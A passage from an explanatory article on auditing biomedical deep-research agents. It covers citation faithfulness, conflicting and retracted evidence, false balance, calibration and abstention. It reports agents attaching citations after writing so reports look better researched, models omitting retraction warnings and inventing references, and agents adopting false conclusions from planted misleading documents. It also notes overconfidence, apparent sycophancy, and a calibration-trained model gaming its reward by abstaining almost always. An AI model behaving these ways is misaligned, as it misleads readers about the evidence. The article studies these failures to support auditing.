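The system caught most of the false facts on the questions the researchers had used to tune it, but missed about half on the others. Answers improved most on the tumor board cases, where 20 got better and three got worse. However, one scientist graded those cases under the supervision of the doctor who had written the system's prompts. Four doctors independently graded the 60 cancer questions, where only six answers improved.

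Some of the benefit may come from revision itself rather than from the guidelines. On a separate test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, Vladika and colleagues compared their fact-checking method with asking the model to criticize and rewrite its own answer. GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 from self-criticism. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, gained 4.4 points from fact-checking and 0.8 from self-criticism. For three newer Gemini models, the two methods did about equally well. Fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as writing the first answer.

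Checking one fact at a time misses omissions. If an answer recommends a drug but leaves out a serious interaction, every fact in it may pass. The method also can't detect errors in the guidelines. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a similar procedure for full reports, which keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest. This procedure searches the same pool of evidence as the original agent, so a misleading document that caused an error in the report could also cause the check to miss it.

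Removing claims can also make a repair look more successful than it is. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* compared three ways of repairing a small model's reports on 63 tasks. The share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 44% to 66–69%, but the share of papers the reports should have cited and did fell from 39% to 27–30%. The repairs worked partly by dropping weak claims, and a combined measure of support and coverage hardly changed. An auditor should therefore count the claims before and after a repair.

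### Linking each claim to a passage

Some designs link each claim to the exact passage behind it, which also saves the reader from searching a whole paper. Anthropic offers this to developers, who supply documents that Claude cites for the claims it draws from them. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool numbers every source sentence and discards any number the model returns that doesn't exist, so every sentence it shows as evidence comes from the source.

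An agent can cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim. When Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o match facts to guideline passages, its first choice was right 75% of the time, and the right passage was among its top three 92% of the time. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) explains that models tend to mistake shared words for support. It favors choosing quotations first and writing from them, which avoids having to find a matching passage later. Even then, the link between a claim and its quotation doesn't show whether the agent ignored a better study.

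### Citations attached after writing

Some agents add their citations at the end. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents after the research is finished and identifies where citations belong, with the aim of giving every claim a source.

This can make a report look better researched than it was. Suppose the writer states, from its training rather than its notes, that the migraine drug cut migraine days by 4.2 a month. The citation step then finds a retrieved trial with the same result and cites it. An auditor will correctly count the claim as supported, because the trial does report that number. But if two other retrieved trials found no benefit, a citation step that looks only for support will leave them out, and the report will appear to rest on a review of the trials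 that the agent never carried out.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation "correct" if the source supports the statement, and "faithful" only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. This definition of "faithful" is stricter than the one most citation audits use. Under it, citations that a system adds in a separate step after writing the answer are unfaithful by design, even when they are correct. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to agree.

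Citing while writing doesn't rule this out. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small model five passages and had it answer with citations. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still available.

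On three question sets based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search and answer correctly had similar rates, though the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points. These were small models answering short questions, so the rates may not apply to current research agents. A citation that didn't move may also have been unfaithful, since the model could have produced the answer without the cited passage.

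Developers still have a reason to add citations afterward, because doing so can improve audit scores. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches, mostly using one small model. Human reviewers found every claim properly supported in 78% of the answers with citations added later, compared with 69% of those with citations written alongside the text. The methods differed in other ways too, so timing may not explain the whole gap. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding citations later helped only models that were already bad at citing.

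Adding a citation or replacing a dead link changes what the reader can check, but not how the agent reached the claim. An auditor with access to the log can see whether the writer's input included the cited source, but showing that the source influenced the sentence requires an experiment such as Khan and Bhuyan's.

The auditor also has to judge the original citation without using evidence found later. In *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, the judge gives one verdict on whether the original citation supports the claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Sources found later can affect only the second verdict. The auditor of a repaired report can apply the same rule by judging the original citations first and publishing those verdicts beside the new ones.

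## Testing whether the answer reports conflicting or retracted evidence

Suppose two of the three trials of the new migraine drug found no benefit. A report that cites only the positive trial can mislead the reader even if its citation recall and precision are perfect.

Omissions on this scale are likely. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that deep research agents retrieved with those that experts cited on the same topics. The best of seven agents found 21% of the experts' papers, and three newer agents found at most 25%. The missed papers may not be opposing ones, but an agent that misses three quarters of the papers experts cite can easily miss all the evidence on one side of a question.

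### When studies really disagree

Two studies disagree only if they give different answers to the same question. Many apparent conflicts disappear once the auditor compares whom the studies enrolled, how much treatment participants received, what the researchers measured and how well they measured it.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) quotes two web pages on whether exercise can lower cholesterol. One recommends workouts because they can raise HDL cholesterol and reduce triglycerides. According to the other, exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol" but strengthens the heart. Both passages could be right, although the test set they come from treats the pages as contradictory. HDL is the "good" cholesterol, so raising it does not lower cholesterol, and triglycerides are a different fat in the blood. Neither passage mentions LDL, the kind of cholesterol that doctors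 usually try to reduce. Because the pages describe different outcomes, a good report would give the effect on each kind of fat separately.

Exercise studies could also differ in population (people with high cholesterol or healthy students), in dose (two short walks a week or daily running) or in quality (20 people for a month or several hundred for a year). *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces conflicts in medical knowledge to changes over time, differing sources and contradictory guidelines. Two guidelines may differ only because one is older, so a report should give the date of each.

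Some disagreements remain after all these comparisons. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of the protein LEF1 in colorectal cancer. Both used the same technique to measure LEF1 in tissue samples. One linked higher levels to longer survival, and the other, published a year later, linked them to shorter survival. A report on LEF1 that cited only one of these studies would be misleading.

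### A test in four parts

The auditor starts with a question whose literature has already been thoroughly surveyed, for example in a recent systematic review. Before running the agent, the auditor lists the main studies on each side, with their size, design and date, and writes down what a fair summary would be. An auditor who waits until after reading the agent's report may accept its selection of studies as reasonable because the report is fluent.

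The agent then answers the question in neutral wording, and the auditor scores four things. In the migraine example, suppose the two negative trials were larger and used half the dose.

| What the auditor scores | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding both sides | The report cites the positive trial and at least one negative trial | It cites only the positive trial |
| Stating the disagreement | It tells the reader that the trials conflict on whether the drug works | It describes the trials in separate sections and never compares them |
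| Explaining it | It points out the difference in dose | It only calls for more research |
| Weighing the evidence | It calls the benefit uncertain, and unproven at the lower dose | It calls the drug effective |

If the agent fails, the auditor can run it again and supply all three trials. If the agent then reports the disagreement, the problem was its search; otherwise, it has a problem with how it reads or writes. None of the studies below scores all four parts on biomedical reports, but together they show how agents and models perform on most of those parts.

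### Searching for the other side

PaperQA2, Skarlinski and colleagues' 2024 agent, was an early system that deliberately looked for contradictions. They took 93 biology papers, extracted about 35 claims from each, and had the agent search the literature for evidence against every claim. It found an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts read its evidence and reasoning for 100 of these and agreed with 70%, which implies about 1.64 real contradictions per paper.

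Agreement was weaker when experts could not see the agent's reasoning. Experts given the same passages and a mixture of contradicted and uncontradicted claims agreed with the agent on 60% of claims and with one another on 76%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the agent was overconfident. They call 1.64 a lower bound, but it may be too high if the agent's reasoning influenced the experts who read it. They also note that a contradicted claim was not necessarily a mistake. For example, one older paper reported a protein in only one part of the cell, and newer research found it in others as well.

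In 2025, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of public tests of search systems, made finding contradicting evidence part of its biomedical track, BioGen. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues) describes the task. Teams received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions, most with papers already known to support them. For each sentence, their systems had to find up to three more supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones among 26.8 million PubMed abstracts. If a system found both kinds, it had to list the contradicting papers first.

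The systems were much worse at finding contradicting papers than supporting ones. The organizers combined precision and recall into an F1 score from 0 to 100. One run by the InfoLab team scored 67.2 for supporting papers and 14.2 for contradicting ones. A run by the SIB team scored 58.9 and 0, and the organizers' baseline scored 44.3 and 4.7. These scores rely on a model judge, Llama 3.3. Part of the gap may also arise because some of the sentences state facts that few papers would dispute, such as that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis.

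*Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan et al., 2026) gives several reasons why contradictory findings are harder to retrieve. They are rarer than supporting ones, and papers often express them through negation, cautious wording or conditions that apply only to certain patients. Many search tools also convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and return the texts closest to the query. "The biomarker is associated with the disease" and "the biomarker is not associated with the disease" share a subject and nearly all their words, so the tool may hardly distinguish them. It finds papers on the topic but tends to rank those that agree with the claim first.

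Sahoo and colleagues therefore built separate searches for supporting and contradicting evidence. The first takes the 100 best keyword matches and reranks them by meaning. The second takes 1,000 keyword matches, keeps sentences that contain one of 23 negation patterns, and has a model check whether each contradicts the claim. On a smaller set of labeled scientific claims, this design scored 0.75 for contradictions, where 1 is perfect, while an elaborate search by meaning scored 0.023. The team came second on contradictions at BioGen.

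However, filtering for negation misses contradictions that don't use words like "not". For example, the finding that LEF1 is associated with shorter survival contradicts the finding that it is associated with longer survival. An auditor looking for missing studies should search for those that report opposite effects as well as those that report no effect.

### Giving a model both sides

A model that finds evidence on both sides may still use it poorly. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. In each of its 920 pairs of web documents, one document supports the correct answer and the other contradicts it. The correct answers are based on scientific evidence, not on the web documents.

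Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, with no document, one document, and both documents in either order. Han and colleagues repeated the test with six open-weight models. The table shows how often the answers were correct.

| What the model received | GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | Average of six open-weight models (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 77.5% | 82.4% |
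| Correct document only | 97.5% | 91.6% |
| Incorrect document only | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 71.4% |

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have beaten the average open-weight model when the incorrect document came first.

Reversing the order of the two documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the open-weight model. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, each with a probability of nearly 100%. The effect on accuracy varied. Phi-4 was 19 points less accurate with the incorrect document first, but the 2-point difference for Qwen3.5-9B could be due to chance. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, lost 7 points in Han and colleagues' test and none in Zhang and colleagues', although both used the same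 documents and prompts. An auditor who supplies documents to an agent should therefore try more than one order and not assume a particular effect size.

Neither study measures whether models disclose conflicting evidence, because the models had to answer "yes" or "no". But the results do show that a reader who sees only a "yes" cannot tell that the same two documents could have produced a "no".

Han and colleagues also tried to identify the answers that a model should withhold. Their abstention score is:

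score = (1 − α) × confidence − α × risk

Here confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, risk is a separate detector's estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong despite high confidence, and α sets the balance between them (0.5 in the main tests). The system answers the questions with the highest scores and declines the others.

When the model answered about a quarter of the questions, its answers were more accurate than those chosen by confidence alone. The average gain was 33 points if the model had seen only the incorrect document, and 14 points if it had seen both documents with the incorrect one first. When it answered three quarters of the questions, the gains were 7 and 4 points.

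Those gains would be hard to reproduce in practice. Each arrangement of documents had its own detector, but in real use nobody would know in advance that the only document found is wrong. A detector trained instead on the drop in the model's confidence, compared with its confidence when given the correct document, did no better than chance in the incorrect-only test. The 920 pairs also share 81 questions, so unless each question appeared only in the training data or only in the test data, the detector could have learned which questions the models get wrong.

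### How one-sided are commercial products?

The *DeepTRACE* audit measures whether products people use mention both sides of a debate. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to four search engines that write answers and to five deep research modes, and reported results as of August 27, 2025. The questions included 168 on public debates from the website ProCon and 135 contributed by experts in fields including medicine and meteorology.

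A model, GPT-5 by default, splits each answer into statements. For the debate questions, it also labels each statement as for, against or neutral, and rates from 1 to 5 how confident the answer sounds. The audit then builds two grids of statements against sources, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. The audit calculates eight measures from these results, and the table gives the lowest and highest result in each group.

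| Measure | Definition | Search engines | Deep research modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers that lack statements for or statements against | 48.7–90.4% | 54.7–94.8% |
| Overconfident answers | Debate answers that are one-sided and have a confidence of 5 | 19.4–81.6% | 0–19.6% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that address the question ÷ all statements | 75.5–85.4% | 12.4–87.5% |
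| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites ÷ all listed sources | 0–36.2% | 0–66.3% |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements | 23.1–47.0% | 12.5–97.5% |
| Source necessity | Fewest sources that would cover every supported statement ÷ listed sources | 50.4–69.0% | 5.5–87.5% |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations | 39.8–68.3% | 50.3–79.1% |
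| Citation thoroughness | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all pairs in which a source supports a statement | 20.5–24.4% | 9.1–87.5% |

Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision. Thoroughness is stricter than most readers would require, since an answer loses points if it cites only one of three listed sources that support a statement.

The comparison between search and deep research is clearest product by product.

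| Product | One-sided: search | One-sided: deep research | Overconfident: search | Overconfident: deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90.4% | 54.7% | 70.7% | 15.2% |
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 63.1% | 81.6% | 5.6% |
| You.com | 51.6% | 63.1% | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Microsoft | 48.7% | 94.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Google | – | 80.1% | – | 11.2% |

Deep research made two products more balanced and two less balanced. On a simple average across products, 71% of deep research answers were one-sided, compared with 69% of search answers, but only 10% were overconfident, compared with 50% for search.

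Deep research does not account for all of that change. OpenAI's search engine ran on GPT-4.5, while its deep research mode ran on GPT-5. GPT-5 with ordinary search was overconfident in 16.4% of answers, so the newer model accounts for nearly all of OpenAI's drop in overconfidence. Microsoft's Think Deeper mode listed fewer than four sources per answer, no more than Microsoft's search engine did, and barely fits the usual definition of a deep research agent.

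The wording of the questions probably raised the rates too. One asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, which invites a one-sided answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that OpenAI's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same debate. They call this sycophancy (going along with the user's view), but the system could also be answering the question as asked. An auditor can distinguish between these explanations by adding a neutral version of the question.

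An answer can also be balanced but poorly supported. You.com's ARI, another research mode in the study, listed almost 200 sources per answer and gave no one-sided answers, but 63% of its relevant statements weren't supported by any listed source. Some of the support figures look doubtful, however. Perplexity's deep research answers contained about six citations each, 58% of them accurate, yet only 2.5% of relevant statements had any supporting source. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for support, so the results on tone are somewhat more reliable.

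### Does asking for balance help?

DeepTRACE gives one verdict per answer. ConflictScore, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) introduced in a paper of that name, works claim by claim. A model compares each claim in a report with each source separately and labels the source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Two scores follow:

CS-C = claims that at least one source supports and at least one contradicts ÷ all claims

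CS-R = the average, over all claims, of contradicting sources ÷ (supporting + contradicting sources)

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. If a report states that the migraine drug reduces migraine days, when one trial supports this and two contradict it, the claim counts as conflicted in CS-C and contributes 0.67 to CS-R. If the report instead states that the drug worked in one trial and failed in two, every trial supports part of the claim. ConflictScore accepts partial support, so this claim contributes nothing to either score, and the report scores better for disclosing the conflict.

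The method found 90% of the conflicts in 2,293 test items about general topics, and 98% of the conflicts it flagged were real. Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contested topics and had them write three-paragraph reports. One prompt did not mention conflict, another briefly asked for caution and all perspectives, and the last gave detailed rules on hedging and attribution. The table shows the share of conflicted claims (CS-C).

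| Model | No mention of conflict | Brief request | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims were conflicted regardless of the prompt. This is weaker evidence against asking for balance than it seems, because the score depends on how the method splits sentences. It may split "Trial A found a benefit, but trial B found none" into two claims, each contradicted by the other trial. A carefully attributed report can then score as badly as a one-sided one, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the detailed rules had this effect. An auditor judging disclosure should keep such a sentence whole.

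Pointing out specific conflicts may work better than a general instruction to consider the evidence. In another test, four models used ten search results to answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, then answered again after being shown the conflicts that ConflictScore had found. Their accuracy rose by one to four percentage points, about one to two points more than with the general instruction.

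### Retracted papers and false documents

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether chat models warn users about retractions. They turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question and put the questions to three models.

| Model | Answers that used a retracted paper | Answers that mentioned the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
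|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT-4o gave no warning in 28 of the 74 answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok 3 gave none in 37 of 69. DeepSeek-V3 avoided retracted papers only because it invented references. None of the models described any of 20 sound papers as retracted.

The questions had the form "Which study concludes that...?", so naming the retracted paper was correct, and the mistake was leaving out the retraction warning. The results therefore don't show how often a model relies on retracted work when the user asks an open question. The models were also from early 2025 and were not deep research agents.

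Checking whether a report cites retracted articles is easy, since the PubMed record of a retracted article links to the retraction notice. The auditor should compare the date of the notice with the date of the run, because the agent could not have reported a later retraction. A retracted trial is harder to notice when the report cites a review that pooled its results, because the review's own record may carry no warning. For reviews that matter to the conclusion, the auditor has to look up the included trials too.

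Most unreliable documents never receive a retraction notice. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models repeated false medical claims from realistic hospital notes or social media health discussions. The study covered nine models and more than a million prompts.

Deep research agents have the same weakness. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* gave agents 100 research tasks and added a document that supported a false conclusion to the material they could retrieve. It tested two open-source agents, each with three different models, and Google's agent. None of the open-source agents' reports reached the false conclusion without the document, but about half did with it. Reports that only mentioned or refuted the false conclusion did not count. Google's agent was also vulnerable.

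The open-source agents adopted false conclusions from documents that all of their models had identified as misleading when asked to check them on their own. This happened most often when the document arrived just before the writing stage, with no further research that might have contradicted it. Telling the agent to verify its evidence and separately checking the finished report each reduced the problem, but neither eliminated it.

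*DRNOISE* (2026) found much the same on 100 tasks in which records establishing the true answer always remained available. One document that directly stated a false answer greatly reduced accuracy, even among agents that otherwise solved most of the tasks. The agents had often retrieved true records but still accepted the false statement. An auditor checking whether a report discloses conflicting evidence should therefore also read the agent's log, which shows whether the agent ever saw that evidence.

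### The problem of false balance

Listing every dissenting study can mislead readers, as omitting them can, because it can make a settled question look open. Some studies will dissent just by chance. Researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, so if ten such trials test a drug that works that well, about two will find no significant benefit. A report that presents those ten trials as a controversy misinforms the reader, even if it cites both sides accurately.

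That report would score well on some of the measures above. DeepTRACE counts an answer as balanced if it includes even one opposing statement. ConflictScore treats all sources equally, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so an unreliable website can create a conflict with a clinical guideline. HealthContradict supplies one document on each side, but the scientific evidence favors one answer. A model that replied "experts disagree" would therefore misrepresent the science, even though it described the two documents fairly.

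An answer should disclose conflicting evidence in proportion to its weight. The BioGen organizers give a sample answer on whether enlarged tonsils and adenoids are related to misaligned teeth and jaws. It reports that "most studies" find a link, then adds that another study concluded that tonsil size is not a risk factor. This tells the reader that there is dissent and roughly how much. The answer would still lose a point in the four-part test because it doesn't explain why the other study disagreed.

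Ten web pages that repeat the result of one small trial provide no more evidence than the trial itself. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned. After the researchers pointed out that several sources disagreed, the model adopted those sources' wrong answer. Asking one model to rate the trustworthiness of its sources before answering raised its accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points, so agents may not yet be able to weigh conflicting evidence without help.

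The auditor also cannot judge the weight of the evidence from the agent's own reference list, which may be one-sided. That judgment has to come from a systematic review or from experts who have not seen the report. Even then, the majority view can be out of date, as with the protein that newer research found in other parts of the cell. A good report can mention a strong new study that contradicts an older consensus and explain why it might matter, without declaring the consensus overturned.

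The test needs both contested and settled questions to catch both omitted and exaggerated disagreement. An agent that always wrote "the evidence is mixed" would appear candid if it were tested only on contested questions. On a contested question, the agent should lose points for leaving out a side. On a settled question with one weak dissenting study, it should lose points for presenting the matter as open, but not for leaving the study out of a short answer.

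## Testing stated confidence and the willingness to leave a question open

A useful report makes clear what its uncertainty is about. Suppose the agent concludes in its report on the migraine drug that "the benefit remains uncertain". The reader cannot tell whether the trials conflict, the agent missed some of them, or it misread one. Conflicting results may call for another trial, and missed papers call for another search, but the reader can settle a possible misreading in minutes by opening the paper.

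| What is uncertain | Possible wording | How the auditor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence settles the question | "Two trials at half the dose found no benefit, so the effect at that dose is unproven." | Compare it with a recent systematic review |
| Whether the agent searched well enough | "This search covered only PubMed and could not open four of the eleven trials it found." | Read the agent's log |
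| Whether the agent read the sources correctly | "The figure of 4.2 days comes from an abstract that does not give the patients' ages." | Read the full paper |

One overall percentage would hide these differences. For example, an agent can be right to trust its reading of three papers but still miss other relevant ones because it assumes there are only three. *DualStake* (2026) describes a research agent that rates its confidence in its evidence and its answer separately. Before any special training, the evidence rating was the better signal of uncertainty. The experiments mainly used small models on general questions, so biomedical agents may behave differently.

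### Calibration in a report of 100 claims

Calibration is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often it is right. If a report marks 20 claims as 90% sure, about 18 should be true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor groups claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the claims:

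ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

Here is an invented report of 100 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0, or 0.105. On average, the stated confidence is 10.5 percentage points away from the accuracy. Some of that gap is chance, because even a perfectly calibrated report with these labels would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average. The ECE also doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so the auditor has to compare confidence with accuracy in each group to see that this report is overconfident.

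"Right" here means true, not just supported by the cited source. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) notes that long reports have no definitive reference answers, which makes direct calibration largely infeasible. An auditor can still grade claims that a systematic review or later results have settled, but those claims are probably easier than the rest.

A low ECE can also be useless. In the invented report, 74 of the 100 claims are right. If the report gave every claim a confidence of 74%, its ECE would be zero, but the reader would not know which claims to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about any constant guess.

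The AUROC and the Brier score also test stated confidence. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right claims above wrong ones no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

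| Labels on the three groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75%, 50% | 0.105 | 0.61 | 0.198 |
| 74% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.192 |
| 80%, 70%, 50% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.184 |

The uninformative report has a slightly better Brier score than the overconfident one. Only the AUROC shows that the uniform labels are useless, so an auditor should publish the AUROC alongside the ECE.

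### Turning "suggests" into a number

Most reports express confidence in words rather than percentages. One reader may take "the trial suggests a benefit" to mean a 60% chance that the drug works, and another 85%. If the 30 claims in the middle group all used "suggests", the report's ECE would be 0.12 with a reading of 60%, 0.09 with 70%, and 0.135 with 85%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats a phrase as a spread of probabilities, with an average reading and a measure of how closely readers agree. An auditor can do something similar by asking several readers what probability each phrase conveys, before anyone grades the claims, and then reporting the ECE as a range.

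A hedging word such as "suggest" can also apply to two different claims. "Animal studies suggest that the drug prevents migraines" may be almost certainly true as a description of the studies but quite unlikely as a prediction about patients, so the auditor has to decide which claim to grade. Rating tone, as DeepTRACE does on a scale from 1 to 5, avoids converting words into percentages but gives no percentage to compare with accuracy.

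Asking the agent for a percentage avoids the conversion too, but the percentages are often inaccurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked leading models how confident they were in their answers. The models routinely gave 90% to 100% and were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence in that range. An auditor also can't assume that a more capable model is better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 general questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

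### Confidence on hard biomedical questions

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three sets. The model answered with and without five retrieved documents. The paper measured the model's confidence as the gap in probability between its two most likely options.

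| Questions | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| Health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Confidence predicted correctness well on the easier questions, where retrieval made little difference, but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most. An agent that searched only when its confidence was low would therefore choose almost at random which specialist questions to look up.

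Other signals did no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, the model's rating of its certainty had an AUROC of 0.39, so higher ratings went with more mistakes. Agreement among five repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.52, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. An auditor should not treat agreement across several runs as a sign that an answer is right.

She and colleagues also asked five newer models to state their confidence. On the specialist questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Three of the five had an AUROC above 0.8 on the licensing exam, but each of those values is based on only 10 to 26 wrong answers.

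A research agent also has to weigh experimental results, which exam questions barely test. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells, along with up to 16 related results, and asking for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not significantly beat that score, although they were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones (AUROC 0.74 and 0.75).

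Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because the probabilities they gave were too low. This is not caution in the usual sense, since a model that gives 10% to a hypothesis with a 40% chance of being true is too sure that it is false. The test's even split between true and false hypotheses may explain part of the problem. Outside the test, most such hypotheses may well be false, so a low starting estimate can be sensible. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse.

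The models also changed their estimates by more than individual results justified. If research agents do the same with papers, one striking trial could influence a report too much. Igoe and colleagues improved an open model by training it with scores that reward accurate probabilities, and the best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82. When they left one of the three biological fields out of the training, the calibration carried over to that field but the ability to rank hypotheses did not.

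*AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) describes an agent that predicts how a drug molecule fits into a protein. The agent's high-confidence choices were right 50% of the time, and its medium-confidence choices were right 75% of the time. The sample was too small to establish that this difference is real, but the agent was also highly confident in its worst error.

### Declining to answer

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the evidence does not settle the question. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that even accurate models often fail to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions when they are uncertain. Offering "abstain" as an explicit option helped far more than using a larger model or more elaborate prompts. An auditor should therefore record whether the question offered that option, since ordinary users rarely offer it.

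Accuracy alone can hide a change in how often a model declines to answer. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) tested a retrieval system for life-science agents on biology questions that the models could decline. It measured coverage (the share of questions answered) and precision (the share of those answers that were right). With retrieval, GPT-4o's coverage fell from 70.2% to 64.8% and its precision rose from 49% to 54%, while its accuracy across all questions stayed at about 35%. GPT-5.4's coverage rose by 6.8 percentage points with no loss of precision.

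Training a model for calibration can make it abstain too often. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics questions. With a reward based on the Brier score, the model declined 98.8% of them, compared with 3% before training. A logarithmic score had the same effect. The model probably abstained because a non-answer is always wrong, so giving it 0% confidence earns full marks for calibration. Two other rewards in the study kept abstention below 1%. The model that Igoe and colleagues trained could not abstain in this way, because it had to give a probability for a hypothesis it had not chosen.

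As with conflicting evidence, the auditor therefore has to test both open and settled questions, and report the share of open questions that the agent leaves open and the share of settled questions that it answers. Evaluating methods for choosing which answers to withhold, such as the conflict-based score from Han and colleagues, also requires both rates.

### OpenBioRQ's checklist

A good answer to an open question explains what researchers know, what is missing and where the evidence comes from, rather than just declining to answer. Jeong grades this with a checklist for each question. A model writes five to eight criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The list then stays the same for all answers and judges.

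One question is whether treatments aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its checklist uses all four kinds of criterion.

| Kind | Criterion for the Alzheimer's question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Must mention (a key fact, mechanism or method) | Better sleep, or sleep drugs such as suvorexant, as preclinical ways to increase clearance | 3 |
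| Must mention | The location of AQP4, a water channel, as a target | 2 |
| Must acknowledge (a gap or uncertainty) | No therapy that specifically targets this system has entered Alzheimer's trials | 3 |
| Must acknowledge | Better clearance may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 |
| Must ground (a claim that needs real evidence) | Cites real preclinical studies | 2 |
| Must avoid (a prohibited behavior) | Claiming that such therapies are proven in people | 3 |
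| Must avoid | Inventing trial results or citations | 2 |

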